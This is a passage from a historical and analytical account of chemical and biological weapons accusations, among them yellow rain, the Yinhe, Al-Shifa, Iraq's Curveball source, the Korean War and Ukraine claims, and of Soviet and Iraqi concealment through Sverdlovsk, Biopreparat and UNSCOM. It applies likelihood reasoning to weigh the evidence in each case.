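Mirocha's published results covered some 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims, and nearly 40% were positive. The strength of this evidence depends on how often people who had not reported an attack also tested positive. According to an internal report of April 1987 from the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center, where Watson worked, Minnesota had tested 146 people as controls, and 24 of them, or 16%, were positive. A positive was therefore only about 2.4 times as common among alleged victims as among controls.

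This is a rough likelihood ratio. After one positive result, an analyst who started with a 50% estimate that an attack had occurred would move to 71%, and one who started at 10% would move to only 21%. The flag in the data centre example had a ratio of 18.

Even 2.4 may be too high, because it compares samples with people, and different periods. The victims' samples date from the early years of the programme, while most of the controls gave theirs in 1984 and 1985. Counting people in both groups and splitting them by period gives a weaker result:

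| Group and years of collection | People tested | People positive | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged victims, 1981–83 | 104 | 33 | 32% |
| Controls, 1981–83 | 21 | 4 | 19% |
| Alleged victims, 1984–85 | 38 | 7 | 18% |
| Controls, 1984–85 | 125 | 20 | 16% |

The ratio is about 1.7 in the first period, based on only 21 controls, and about 1.1 in the second. Some of the alleged victims may never have been exposed to any toxin, in which case the rate for the whole group would understate the rate among those who were. If half of them were truly exposed, a 40% rate overall would mean 64% among the exposed, and the ratio would rise to about 4, which is still weak evidence for a public charge of treaty violation.

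More positives from the same laboratory added little to Washington's case because they were not independent tests. If contamination was the cause, it could have affected many samples. When the laboratory analysed a second portion of a positive sample, that portion never tested positive. The 1987 report concluded that the blood and urine results could not serve as evidence that anyone had used these toxins as weapons, though its data don't rule out that someone did.

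The delay before blood samples were taken made the positive results even harder to interpret. Army researchers injected monkeys with T-2 and found that its main breakdown product was a useful sign of poisoning for only about six hours. Most refugees gave blood weeks after the attacks they described.

### The defenders' replies

Watson and other defenders argued that the toxins had decayed before the government laboratories tested for them. According to Tucker, the Army and Porton Down stored most of their samples for months while they developed reliable tests, and Minnesota never tested most of those samples. A Naval Research Laboratory study found that trichothecenes on leaves react with the plant and disappear from the surface in less than a week. Many of the negative results may therefore be weak evidence of what was originally on the leaves.

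Toxin decay is not a convincing defense of the positive results, though. Sample C-168-81 was seven months old when it went to Minnesota, and it still gave the highest reading. It was a powder, so the leaf study may not apply to it, but Meselson and Robinson know of no experiment showing that the toxins would break down under the Army's and Porton Down's storage conditions.

Defenders also pointed out that the reported attacks matched other intelligence on military operations. Haig's report claimed a match for every incident said to involve lethal agents. But the refugees came from places under attack, where conventional weapons injured many people. The matches are therefore not strong evidence, since false reports could have matched just as often. The dates are also doubtful. When the joint team questioned three families from neighbouring houses, the families could not agree on the date of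 an attack to within four months. The team noted that the Hmong reckoned time by seasons, so the exact dates in earlier records probably came largely from the interviewers.

Reports of lethal attacks fell sharply in 1983, and the Reagan administration credited its own pressure on Moscow. Meselson replied that reports would also fall if they had been mistaken all along and American interviewers had stopped accepting them uncritically. The decline is about equally likely under either explanation, so it doesn't favor one over the other. Bees also defecated outside rebel villages, as Jiangsu showed, and in February 1984 the joint team investigated four incidents of yellow spots inside Thailand. This answers defenders of the accusation who asked why bees would defecate only on rebel villages.

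Later findings cast doubt on Haig's statement that the toxins were not native to the region. Canadian investigators found trichothecenes in the blood of 5 out of 270 people in Thailand who had reported no attack, and in 1987 Porton Down found them in Thai food crops. Watson objected that the Canadians had sampled soldiers in Bangkok, whose refrigerated food could grow toxins that a Hmong villager would never eat. That is a fair criticism of the controls, but it does not explain the toxins found in the crops.

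Crocker never changed his mind. In a 2012 interview introduced by Zadrozny for an American diplomatic history association, he argued that victims from three countries could not have coordinated their stories. He also cited blood that tested positive, which an ABC News crew had filmed from the moment it was drawn until it left on a plane for the United States. The film is good evidence for the chain of custody (the record of who held a sample between collection and analysis), but it cannot rule out contamination in the laboratory or toxins from food.

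### A reassessment in 2007

The most serious later defence of the charge is Katz and Singer's *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (2007). Using 8,529 pages of newly declassified documents and interviews with 48 experts, they sorted the evidence into 12 blocks, such as medical records, autopsies and intercepted communications. They graded each block for reliability and for how strongly it supported three hypotheses. The deliberate-attack hypothesis averaged 7.6, natural causes 5.4 and fabrication 3. They concluded that someone had used lethal chemical or toxin weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, but could not identify the agent, the intent or the source.

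Katz and Singer first tried the method on the Soviet anthrax outbreak of 1979, Sherlock Holmes stories and episodes of *Law and Order*, and it picked the right answers. They admit that the grades depend on their own judgement. The bigger problem is that the attack data, the Hmong interviews and the comparison of claims across countries are treated as separate blocks of evidence, but all three rely heavily on refugee accounts, so an error in those accounts counts several times. Katz and Singer also write that all the US government's control samples were negative, which the 1987 report contradicts.

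Critics of the bee explanation make a stronger case when they point out its limits. It does not cover the 69 attacks reported in Afghanistan, where such bee showers are unknown, or the quarter of all reported attacks that did not come from the air. Some environmental samples that tested positive for T-2 contained no pollen. Bees also cannot explain the deaths, though disease, hunger and ordinary weapons could. Meselson and Robinson accept that riot-control agents such as tear gas were in use, and Tucker thought an unidentified chemical could have been involved.

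Haig's charge that the Soviet Union supplied mycotoxins remains unsupported, because the evidence for the toxins did not hold up when checked. Suspicion of Moscow was reasonable, since defectors later revealed that the Soviet Union had a huge secret biological weapons programme. But Kenneth Alibek, a former deputy head of part of that programme, doubted that it had made mycotoxins in large quantities, though he did not know all of the military's work. At the 1991 hearings on his nomination to head the CIA, Robert Gates admitted that the agency's allegation of Soviet chemical warfare in Afghanistan had been "false".

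Washington has not said the same about Laos and Cambodia. The Reagan administration repeated the accusation in its 1987 report on Soviet treaty compliance. Tucker in 2001, Meselson and Robinson in 2008, and Zadrozny in 2021 all wrote that the government had not retracted it. Tucker asked for the remaining secret evidence, but the government refused on security grounds. According to Katz and Singer, the blood and leaf samples no longer exist, so nobody can test them again.

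## How did other accusations of chemical and biological weapons go wrong?

Between 1993 and 2003 the United States made three more accusations that failed, about a Chinese cargo ship, a Sudanese factory and Iraqi weapons. American officials seem to have believed each charge when they made it, but they went ahead without a check that might have prevented the mistake. The germ-weapon charges that China and North Korea made in 1952, and that Russia made in 2022, appear to have been deliberately false.

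### The Yinhe, 1993

In July 1993, American intelligence officers concluded that the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship, was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. Both chemicals have industrial uses but can also be used to make mustard gas. John Tkacik, then the State Department's lead China analyst, recalled in an interview excerpted in *Spy vs Spy* (van Heijst, 2018) that officials thought the intelligence was "solid gold". The intelligence went to the White House, where the national security adviser, Anthony Lake, was determined to stop the ship.

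The CIA worried that the Chinese would get rid of the evidence if Washington told Beijing what it knew, so American diplomats held back their protest until the ship had left Chinese ports. Waiting protected any evidence there was, but the Americans lost the chance to have the container opened on a Chinese dock.

When the ship reached Singapore, customs officers found the suspect container on its cargo list. The containers stood so close together in the hold that nobody could open the doors, so the officers shone flashlights between the containers and gave up. Tkacik still cited the cargo list as support for the charge, but the list showed only that a container with the right number was going to Iran, not what was inside it.

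American officials first tried quietly to persuade China to turn the Yinhe around. In early August China made the dispute public and denied the charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. American warships and planes followed the ship while diplomats looked for a port that would let it dock. Saudi officials then led a search at Dammam, with Chinese and American teams present. The suspect container held toys and ballpoint pens. The inspectors also searched the rest, more than 600 containers. The Roanoke Times' *China Rebukes U.S. Error* reported that they found some chemicals, but apparently not the consignment Washington had described.

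Some American officials privately insisted that the chemicals had been aboard and that someone had unloaded or dumped them on the way. That is possible, but American attachés had watched the ship for its whole 12-hour stop in Jakarta, and the crew couldn't open the container in the hold, so they would have had trouble emptying it at sea. Tkacik never learned whether China had planted the story or the shipment had missed the sailing. One senior official told the Los Angeles Times that it didn't matter whether the chemicals were on the ship, as long as people noticed that the United States would act.

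China demanded a public apology and compensation, and the shipowner, COSCO, claimed $12.93 million (Liu 1993, *PRC Monthly Chronology*). The State Department called the inconvenience "unfortunate" and did not apologise.

The greater harm was to later accusations. Tkacik said that from then on, Chinese officials brought up the Yinhe when Americans came to them with intelligence about arms sales. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, feared that the affair would make everyone "super-cautious". Some later suspicions were well founded. The Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran* described real sales and suggested that the memory of the Yinhe might make Washington reluctant to confront China without conclusive evidence. A false accusation can therefore make later violations more likely to be missed.

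The Yinhe incident has become a story of national humiliation in China. Chinese accounts often add that the Americans cut off the ship's satellite navigation signal, and the South China Morning Post links the incident to China's decision to start building its own navigation system, BeiDou, in 1994. But the newspaper has also quoted a Chinese colonel who attributed the decision to a different humiliation, the loss of satellite signals during missile tests, so the Yinhe was probably not the only reason.

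### Al-Shifa, 1998

On 20 August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum. The strike killed one employee and wounded eleven, according to *The 25th Anniversary of a Shameful Act of US State Terrorism*, a hostile account published by ZNetwork. The main physical evidence was one soil sample that a CIA operative had secretly collected near the plant. American officials said it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX.

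The CIA had concluded that nothing except VX production, not even an accident, could explain so much EMPTA in the soil, according to The New York Review of Books. In Bayes' rule, this means giving such a result no chance of occurring at an innocent site, which ignores mislabelled samples, dirty equipment and laboratory mistakes. If these together produced a false result once in 50 tests, a figure chosen only for illustration, the likelihood ratio would be at most 50. An analyst who had given the plant a 1% chance of making VX should then go no higher than about 34%, and one who started at 20% should go no higher than about 93%. Testing at a second laboratory would have been a cheap way to narrow that range before anyone launched a missile.

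The US government never published its analysis of the soil, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chemists tested a control sample or whether a second laboratory examined the soil. It also refused to let an independent laboratory test the soil and rejected Sudan's call for a UN investigation, as Human Rights Watch reported. Sudan had not yet joined the CWC, so the OPCW had no right to inspect the plant.

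*Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) describes tests commissioned by the plant's owner, Salah Idris. European laboratories tested samples from the ruins of Al-Shifa for EMPTA and for EMPA, the substance it turns into, and found neither. One laboratory added EMPTA to Sudanese soil and could recover less than 2% of it after five days, but EMPA probably lasts for years. British scientists had found a very similar residue of the nerve agent sarin in a Kurdish village four years after an attack.

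Idris stood to benefit from this result, and the people who collected the samples could have missed a contaminated patch. But other chemists could have repeated the tests on the site, whereas nobody outside the government could test the CIA's soil. EMPTA's rapid breakdown also raises a question about the American result. Officials said the laboratory analysed the soil a month after its collection, by which time little EMPTA should have remained unless someone had preserved the sample carefully.

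Other parts of the case were weak. The American government called the plant "Sudanese Government-controlled" in a statement that the Acronym Institute reprinted, but the plant belonged to Idris. The security firm Kroll Associates found no sign of secret work there, according to the World Socialist Web Site (1999). The New York Review of Books raised the possibility that the missiles hit the wrong place, because a former associate of Osama bin Laden had testified about a different compound a few miles away. If so, the general suspicion might still be right, but that would not explain the EMPTA in soil from Al-Shifa.

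The United States accused Sudan again in 2025, this time of using chemical weapons in its civil war. It published no evidence when it first imposed sanctions that January, and Sudan complained that Washington had bypassed the OPCW, according to the Arms Control Association's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*. Both countries now belong to the CWC. The charge may well be true, but after the 1998 accusation Sudan is unlikely to accept evidence that Washington keeps secret. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reports further sanctions and continued denials.

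### Iraq, 2002–03

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had a chemical weapons stockpile of up to 500 tonnes, and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. All three judgments were wrong. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the American-led invasion and published its final report under Charles Duelfer in 2004, found no biological weapons and no substantial chemical stockpile. The *Case Study* by the Silberman-Robb Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed, gives the fullest account of how the agencies reached these judgments.

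Earlier errors in the opposite direction are part of the explanation. In 1990 the agencies had estimated that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the 1991 Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer. They had also badly underestimated its germ weapons, which Iraq hid until 1995. The commission found that analysts, chastened by these errors, began to require evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons.

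When UN inspections in 1991 proved more intrusive than Saddam Hussein had expected, he ordered his son-in-law Hussein Kamil to destroy Iraq's germ weapons. Iraq was pretending that it had never had any, so it couldn't invite inspectors to watch, and it later had no convincing way to account for the missing stock. Only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about some of these decisions. American intelligence agencies counted the gaps in Iraq's accounts as a reason to think that the weapons still existed.

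The most alarming claim was that Iraq made germ weapons in laboratories on trucks and railway wagons. It came almost entirely from an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who was talking to German intelligence. The Germans would not let the Americans question him and passed on summaries instead. From January 2000 to September 2001, the Pentagon's human intelligence service distributed almost 100 reports from Curveball. It did not try to check who he was or what access he had, because it saw itself as a "conduit" and thought judging the source was the analysts' job. The analysts mainly considered whether his technical descriptions were plausible, which they were.

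US intelligence had several warnings about Curveball. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the path that he said the trucks used, but analysts suggested Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. That autumn, over lunch, a German representative told a CIA division chief that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be making things up. The division chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed there was plenty of other evidence. At a meeting in December, a CIA officer argued that nobody had vetted Curveball properly, but the analyst who believed him won the argument.

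There was little other evidence, only single reports from three more people who described mobile laboratories. In May 2002 the Pentagon issued a notice that one of them was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw the report, so analysts used it again within months. Another took back the story after the war. The CIA also claimed in an internal memorandum that American contractors had built a working copy of Curveball's design. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that the arms control specialist Milton Leitenberg investigated and found that the contractors had apparently produced only drawings.

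On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claims about mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council. Nobody had told him about the doubts over Curveball. After the invasion, troops found two trailers that the CIA called probable germ factories, but the Iraq Survey Group concluded that they were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reported that investigators also found Curveball was outside Iraq at times when he claimed to have done weapons work there.

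The agencies also misread the absence of evidence. In one memorandum, CIA analysts argued that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM", the UN inspectors, showed that the laboratories were well hidden. But a failed search should lower the odds that something is there. How much depends on the quality of the search: a failure halves the odds if the inspectors had a 50% chance of finding a real laboratory, but barely changes them if they had a 5% chance. Failing to find something never raises the odds that it exists, however poor the search. By explaining every failure as concealment, the analysts had made their theory nearly impossible to disprove.

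The commission blamed US intelligence agencies for hiding how little they knew, not for suspecting Iraq, which other countries' intelligence services also did. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, but its mandate did not cover how politicians had used those judgements. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles, but the Bush administration went to war in March 2003 without waiting for them to finish. The war killed more than 100,000 people.

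### The Korean War, 1952

During the Korean War, North Korea and China accused the United States of germ warfare. The main campaign began on 22 February 1952, when North Korea's foreign minister said that American aircraft had dropped insects carrying plague, cholera and other diseases. Within weeks China was alleging hundreds of such flights, though neither country ever claimed to have shot down an aircraft carrying germ weapons.

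Two groups of foreign visitors, both sent by Soviet front organisations, endorsed the charge that the United States had used biological weapons in the Korean War. One was made up of lawyers and the other of scientists led by the British biochemist Joseph Needham. Leitenberg (2016) points out in *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* that neither group did any fieldwork. They accepted the specimens and testimony their hosts supplied, as Needham openly acknowledged. China and North Korea rejected offers of an investigation by the World Health Organization and the Red Cross. That refusal doesn't prove bad faith, since Washington also refused an outside investigation over Al-Shifa.

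The stronger evidence comes from the accusers. After Stalin's death in 1953, Soviet leaders told Mao Zedong in a message that they had been misled and that the accusations were "fictitious". Other Soviet documents from that spring, which became public in 1998, describe how Soviet advisers in North Korea helped fabricate evidence.

In 2013, a Chinese journal published a posthumous memoir by Wu Zhili, who had run the health service of the Chinese forces in Korea. It begins on 29 January 1952, when Chinese troops reported insects in the snow around their trenches. Wu's laboratory found no dangerous bacteria on the insects, and nobody had fallen suspiciously ill. American trenches were only ten metres away in places, and every Korean house had fleas. Wu told the Chinese commander, Peng Dehuai, that there was no proof of germ warfare, and Peng accused him of speaking for the enemy.

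Wu kept his job and helped to prepare the evidence. One assistant made a five-day trip to fetch two tubes of plague bacteria from China, and Wu had to win over a lieutenant who refused to lie to Needham's commission about where he had found fleas. Wu called it a "false alarm", but Leitenberg argues that this can describe only the first week or so. After that, officials knew that their own tests had found nothing. Even the start may not have been an honest mistake. Tibor Meray, a Hungarian journalist who was in North Korea during the war, reported peasants' stories that Chinese soldiers had put packets of insects in the snow. Nobody has established who decided to begin the campaign.

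In 2008 Qu Aiguo, a Chinese military historian, objected that the Soviet documents are copies, that the Russian government had not confirmed them, and that they came out of a power struggle in which Lavrentiy Beria was attacking Nikita Khrushchev's allies. The power struggle is the most serious problem, because it gave Beria a reason to exaggerate. Leitenberg accepts that it happened but denies that it makes the documents false. Russian archive records he published in 2016 confirm that the Soviet leadership discussed the matter in April 1953, but they don't show that Beria's claims were accurate. Wu's memoir is better support, since Wu had no part in the Soviet feud. Leitenberg adds that in 1952 the only germ weapon the United States had produced was a wheat disease, which its accusers never mentioned.

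The accusation has persisted despite all this. Qu concluded that one could not deny that the Americans had used germ weapons, a weaker claim than the usual Chinese statement that they did. The Washington Times (2021) reported that a Chinese television drama had revived the accusation, and the essay *On the Biological Warfare “Hoax” Thesis* argues that the Soviet documents are forgeries. North Korea also still insists that the accusation is true.

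### The laboratories in Ukraine, 2022

On 6 March 2022, ten days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Russian Defence Ministry claimed that Ukrainian laboratories had hurriedly destroyed plague, anthrax and other germs to hide a military programme financed by the Pentagon.

Some of the facts behind this charge were real. The US Defense Department had spent about $200 million since 2005 on Ukrainian public health and veterinary laboratories, under a programme that grew out of efforts to secure dangerous materials after the Soviet collapse. Ukraine had also destroyed germs, which the World Health Organization said it had advised in case the fighting let them escape. Disease laboratories in a war zone would probably destroy germs whether or not they had worked on weapons, so the destruction was weak evidence of a violation.

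Russia published lists of the destroyed strains, and several Russian biologists who read them said publicly that the collections looked like those of ordinary public health laboratories. Russia later also cited the fact that a Ukrainian company had asked a Turkish manufacturer whether a drone could carry spraying equipment, and an American patent for a drone that would release infected mosquitoes. Neither shows that anyone built a weapon. On 11 March the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

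The United States and Ukraine deny the charge, and neither the BWC's members nor the Security Council upheld it. Russia still maintains it, and China has backed Russia's calls for answers. Soviet and Chinese papers mostly settled the question of motive for the Korean War accusations, but no comparable archive has opened for this one. The timing of the charge, and the use of routine laboratory records as proof of a weapons programme, suggest that Moscow wanted a justification for the war, though some Russian officials may have believed the charge.

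The table sorts these accusations, along with yellow rain, by what mainly went wrong.

| Accusation | Type of failure | What went wrong | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow rain, 1981 | Sample and source | One laboratory reported toxins that others could not find, and interviewers asked leading questions | A second laboratory before the public charge |
| Yinhe, 1993 | Source | Washington trusted a tip about one container | Opening the container before confronting China |
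| Al-Shifa, 1998 | Sample | The case rested on one secret soil sample | Independent analysis of the same soil |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | Source and inference | Analysts believed a fabricator and took missing evidence as a sign of concealment | Direct questioning of Curveball, and time for UN inspectors |
| Korean War, 1952 | Motive | Officials pressed the charge after their own tests had found nothing | A visit by the World Health Organization or the Red Cross |
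| Ukraine, 2022 | Motive, probably | Russia presented disease laboratories as weapons sites | Outside experts' review of the evidence before the charge |

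## How did the Soviet Union and Iraq conceal biological weapons programmes?

Both governments hid their programmes in institutes and factories that did some civilian work, or could pass for civilian, and gave innocent explanations that outsiders could not easily check. The Soviet Union denied its violation for 17 years after the BWC came into force in 1975. Iraq concealed its programme for four years from UN inspectors who had extraordinary powers.

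### The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people east of the Urals. Reports reached the West early the next year, and American analysts re-examined satellite pictures and intercepted messages from the time of the outbreak. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, they found signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited and that there had been roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city.

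In March 1980 an American intelligence committee concluded that there was a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the site. The State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, a declassified copy of that judgement, records the department's dissent. The department agreed that the accident had involved germ weapon stocks, but saw too little evidence that the site was still producing them.

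Moscow replied that people had eaten contaminated meat or handled sick animals. This was a good cover story because some of it was true. Anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before 1917, and sheep and cattle south of the city died of it that spring. Soviet doctors reported finding the bacteria in meat from two households, according to an article Meselson wrote for the Federation of American Scientists (1988). City officials had also acted as if meat were to blame, putting up posters warning against uninspected meat and burning it at highway checkpoints.

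Meselson, the leading critic of the yellow rain charge, advised the US government on Sverdlovsk in 1980. In the Statecraft interview *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, he explained why the meat story seemed plausible. Textbooks said that anthrax took five to seven days to cause illness, yet new cases had appeared over six weeks. Bad meat kept in refrigerators could explain that better than a cloud of germs, which would soon be gone. Meselson also noticed that four cases lay in a straight line, and thought a highway might explain it.

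In 1988 two Soviet doctors who had worked on the outbreak presented their figures in the United States. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 skin infections, and 64 deaths. Meselson and three future co-authors thought the doctors had made a plausible case but wanted more evidence. The figures should perhaps have worried them more, because natural anthrax is almost always a skin infection and rarely intestinal, as *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* notes.

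After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson finally got permission to investigate in Sverdlovsk. The KGB had seized the hospital records, so *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) relied on a list of 68 dead that the government had drawn up to compensate families. The team compared this list with gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies. The pathologists had concluded that the victims inhaled the bacteria. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with relatives and survivors to find out where patients had been before they fell ill.

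The team mapped the probable daytime locations of 66 patients in the first week of April. Sixty were in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Farther along the same line, livestock had died in six villages, the most distant 50 km away. Some patients lived and worked outside the strip, but five of them had attended army reserve classes inside it.

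The reservists also helped to date the release. Their classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Weather data from the city's airport showed that, between those dates, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April. Wind from that direction accounted for fewer than 2% of reports during the rest of the month, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Contaminated meat would not explain why cases followed one day's wind, or why they matched where people spent their days better than where they lived.

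The long run of new cases was no longer evidence against a cloud as the source, because the usual estimate of the time from infection to illness rested on very little human data. Experiments on monkeys had also shown that the bacteria could survive in the lungs for weeks. A Russian critic objected that a leak should have caused far more cases close to the compound. Meselson and colleagues replied that a cloud widens as it thins, so the number of people infected need not fall quickly with distance.

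Meselson called the result "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. The map of victims was strong proof that the bacteria had escaped from Compound 19, but it could not show why they were there. Officials at the site said they had been developing a vaccine, which the BWC allows. Ken Alibek, a former official of the Soviet programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter. His testimony connected the leak to a weapons programme.

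American officials combined Sverdlovsk and yellow rain into one case against Moscow, as Wampler and Blanton (2001) describe in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*. They were right about Sverdlovsk, but the evidence for yellow rain proved unreliable. Meselson, a critic of both charges, was right that yellow rain was bee droppings but had leaned towards tainted meat as the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The quality of the evidence was therefore a better guide than the reputation of the accuser or the critic. Satellite pictures, intercepts and personal reports about Sverdlovsk were unlikely to share the same mistake, whereas the yellow rain charge depended on refugee interviews and one laboratory. In both cases, independent scientists made the most progress when they could work where the events had happened, which Moscow delayed for 13 years at Sverdlovsk.

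### How Biopreparat hid its work

Biopreparat was a network of research institutes and factories that the Soviet Union created in 1973, the year after it signed the BWC. It was officially civilian, but its main purpose was to develop and produce germ weapons. Slides on its history from CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, describe a system of cover stories, or "legends". The open legend was that an institute did civilian work, and about 15% of the work really was civilian. The closed legend, for staff who had to know more, was that the institute was developing defences against germ weapons. Only people with a special clearance officially knew that the institute was developing weapons for attack. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance.

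Many others probably guessed. Igor Domaradski, who headed the programme's research council, said that only a child could have failed to understand the work. But a scientist who officially knew nothing could have told a foreign visitor little except the civilian story. When *Pravda* announced that the BWC had entered into force, it did not print the articles that set out what the treaty banned.

The managers of the Soviet programme deceived their own government too. After a British and American protest in 1990, Alibek delivered their written denial to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Karpov told Alibek he knew that "none of what is written here is true". CISSM names only four people who supposedly knew everything, including Mikhail Gorbachev but not Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze. A diplomat who denies a violation may therefore believe the denial, so apparent sincerity is weak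 evidence of compliance.

Soviet security officers told the scientists that the United States was also making germ weapons. Washington had itself encouraged this belief. After it renounced such weapons in November 1969, it continued a deception operation until 1971 that tried to create a false positive by suggesting it had kept a secret programme. CISSM calls this "inconceivably stupid", but found no mention of the operation in the available Politburo papers or in accounts of the decision to expand the Soviet programme, so it may have had no effect.

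By the mid-1980s British and American intelligence had collected a great deal of information on the Soviet programme, according to *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) by David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits that followed. Kelly writes that it took a defector to get national leaders' attention. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. George Bush and Margaret Thatcher then confronted Gorbachev with what Pasechnik had revealed. Gorbachev said he would find out, and later said the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

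Soviet leaders had begun preparing for inspectors in 1986, when talks on a chemical weapons treaty raised the prospect of foreign visits. The Politburo started planning to destroy the germ weapon stocks and the lines that filled the weapons. The military repeatedly extended the deadline, and advanced research continued. The threat of inspection led Moscow to get rid of weapons, as inspections are meant to, but destroying them also removed much of the evidence of the violation.

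### The visits of 1991–94

American and British experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Long negotiations before the visits gave the hosts time to clean up and rehearse cover stories. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, the home of Vector, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, officials described weapons test chambers as equipment for agricultural projects.

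The Soviet government demanded visits in return. In December 1991 its team saw derelict bunkers and production equipment from the old American programme, and claimed that the United States had kept a capability in reserve. Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, took part in the visits in both countries. He defected to the United States in autumn 1992 and confirmed that the Soviet hosts had deceived the visitors.

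Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the programme to end. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain issued a joint statement known as the Trilateral Agreement. Under it, Russia would accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, provided that visitors protected trade secrets. Visits to military sites were supposed to follow.

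Western teams made four more site visits in October 1993 and January 1994, including a second visit to Obolensk. At the other three sites, they saw signs of past weapons work, such as large production plants in hardened buildings and safety measures much stricter than the current work needed. Kelly thinks the visits confirmed Pasechnik's account of these sites, though they produced no "smoking gun". Disputes over where a site ended also limited the teams' access. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, suspect organisations occupied neighbouring buildings, but the Russians would open these only if the visitors gave up another site.

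Russian teams visited Western companies in 1994. They suspected Evans Medical, in Liverpool, of making anthrax, but the company had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops. With help from government advisers, it used managed access to show the Russians that their suspicion was wrong. Pfizer, an American drug company, was so worried about its trade secrets that it let the Russians into two plants only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to have harmed Pfizer's business, but he believes the industry's hostile reaction contributed to the United States' decision to reject a BWC inspection system in 2001.

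The process broke down over the military sites, which Russia never opened. Its negotiators wanted a full set of rules and definitions before any visit there, and they wanted access to American military medical laboratories overseas. Their proposed rules would have limited visits to two days and kept inspectors out of parts of a site. By 1994, according to CISSM, the Russian military and defence industry were overturning concessions the foreign ministry had made. The United States and Britain described their own past programmes in confidence, but the account Russia gave in October was far less complete than they had expected.

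Kelly also blames the principle of equal access for both sides, which let Russia answer questions about its own violation with accusations against the West. But he accepts that the process might have stopped sooner without return visits. London and Washington had other business with Moscow and did not want to weaken Yeltsin. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, sent Washington a letter about the matter, and nobody answered it.

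By then Russia had dismantled some equipment and converted some plants, partly because it had run out of money. But Western experts could not agree whether the weapons programme was active, dormant or beyond revival. Kelly traces this disagreement to the incomplete Russian accounts. When the hosts refused to explain something, the visitors relied on intelligence from elsewhere, which they did not all interpret the same way.

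### Iraq's missing growth medium

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure it did. UNSCOM's inspectors could arrive without notice, install cameras and question staff. Iraq told them that its only military work on germs had been a research project with ten people.

The inspectors used material accounting, comparing what a state has acquired with what it can show it has used or still holds. They mainly tracked growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *New Era Threat*, UNSCOM made its first breakthrough in late 1994, when it found that an Iraqi government agency had imported 39 tonnes of the medium. Iraq said the medium was for diagnostic tests in hospitals. The inspectors could find only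 22 tonnes. Their April 1995 report examined Iraq's explanations (United Nations, 1995).

| Iraq's explanation | What UNSCOM found |
|---|---|
| Hospitals needed the medium for diagnosis. | All Iraq's hospitals together used less than 200 kg a year, so 39 tonnes would have lasted almost 200 years. The medium had a guaranteed life of four to five years. |
| The quantity and the large drums were a one-off mistake. | Iraq bought more in 1989 and 1990, while its health ministry went on ordering the usual small packages. |
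| The missing 17 tonnes went to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed it all in 1991, along with the records. | Iraq said that it had sent none to areas without riots. It never resupplied the hospitals, although it had plenty left. |
| Documents proved the deliveries. | Iraq admitted that it had "recreated" the documents. |

Any one of these explanations might have been true of an honest but badly run ministry. Iraq could be innocent only if all of them were true, and the admission about the documents made each of the others harder to believe.

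UNSCOM also suspected a plant called Al Hakam, which Iraq said it had built to make animal feed. The plant had expensive safety features that a feed plant does not need, and Iraq had falsified the paperwork for some of its equipment. By April 1995, UNSCOM had 16 cameras there, which could record what the plant was doing at the time but not what Iraq had built it for. The inspectors therefore reported only a "high risk" that Iraq had bought the materials for weapons and used some of them.

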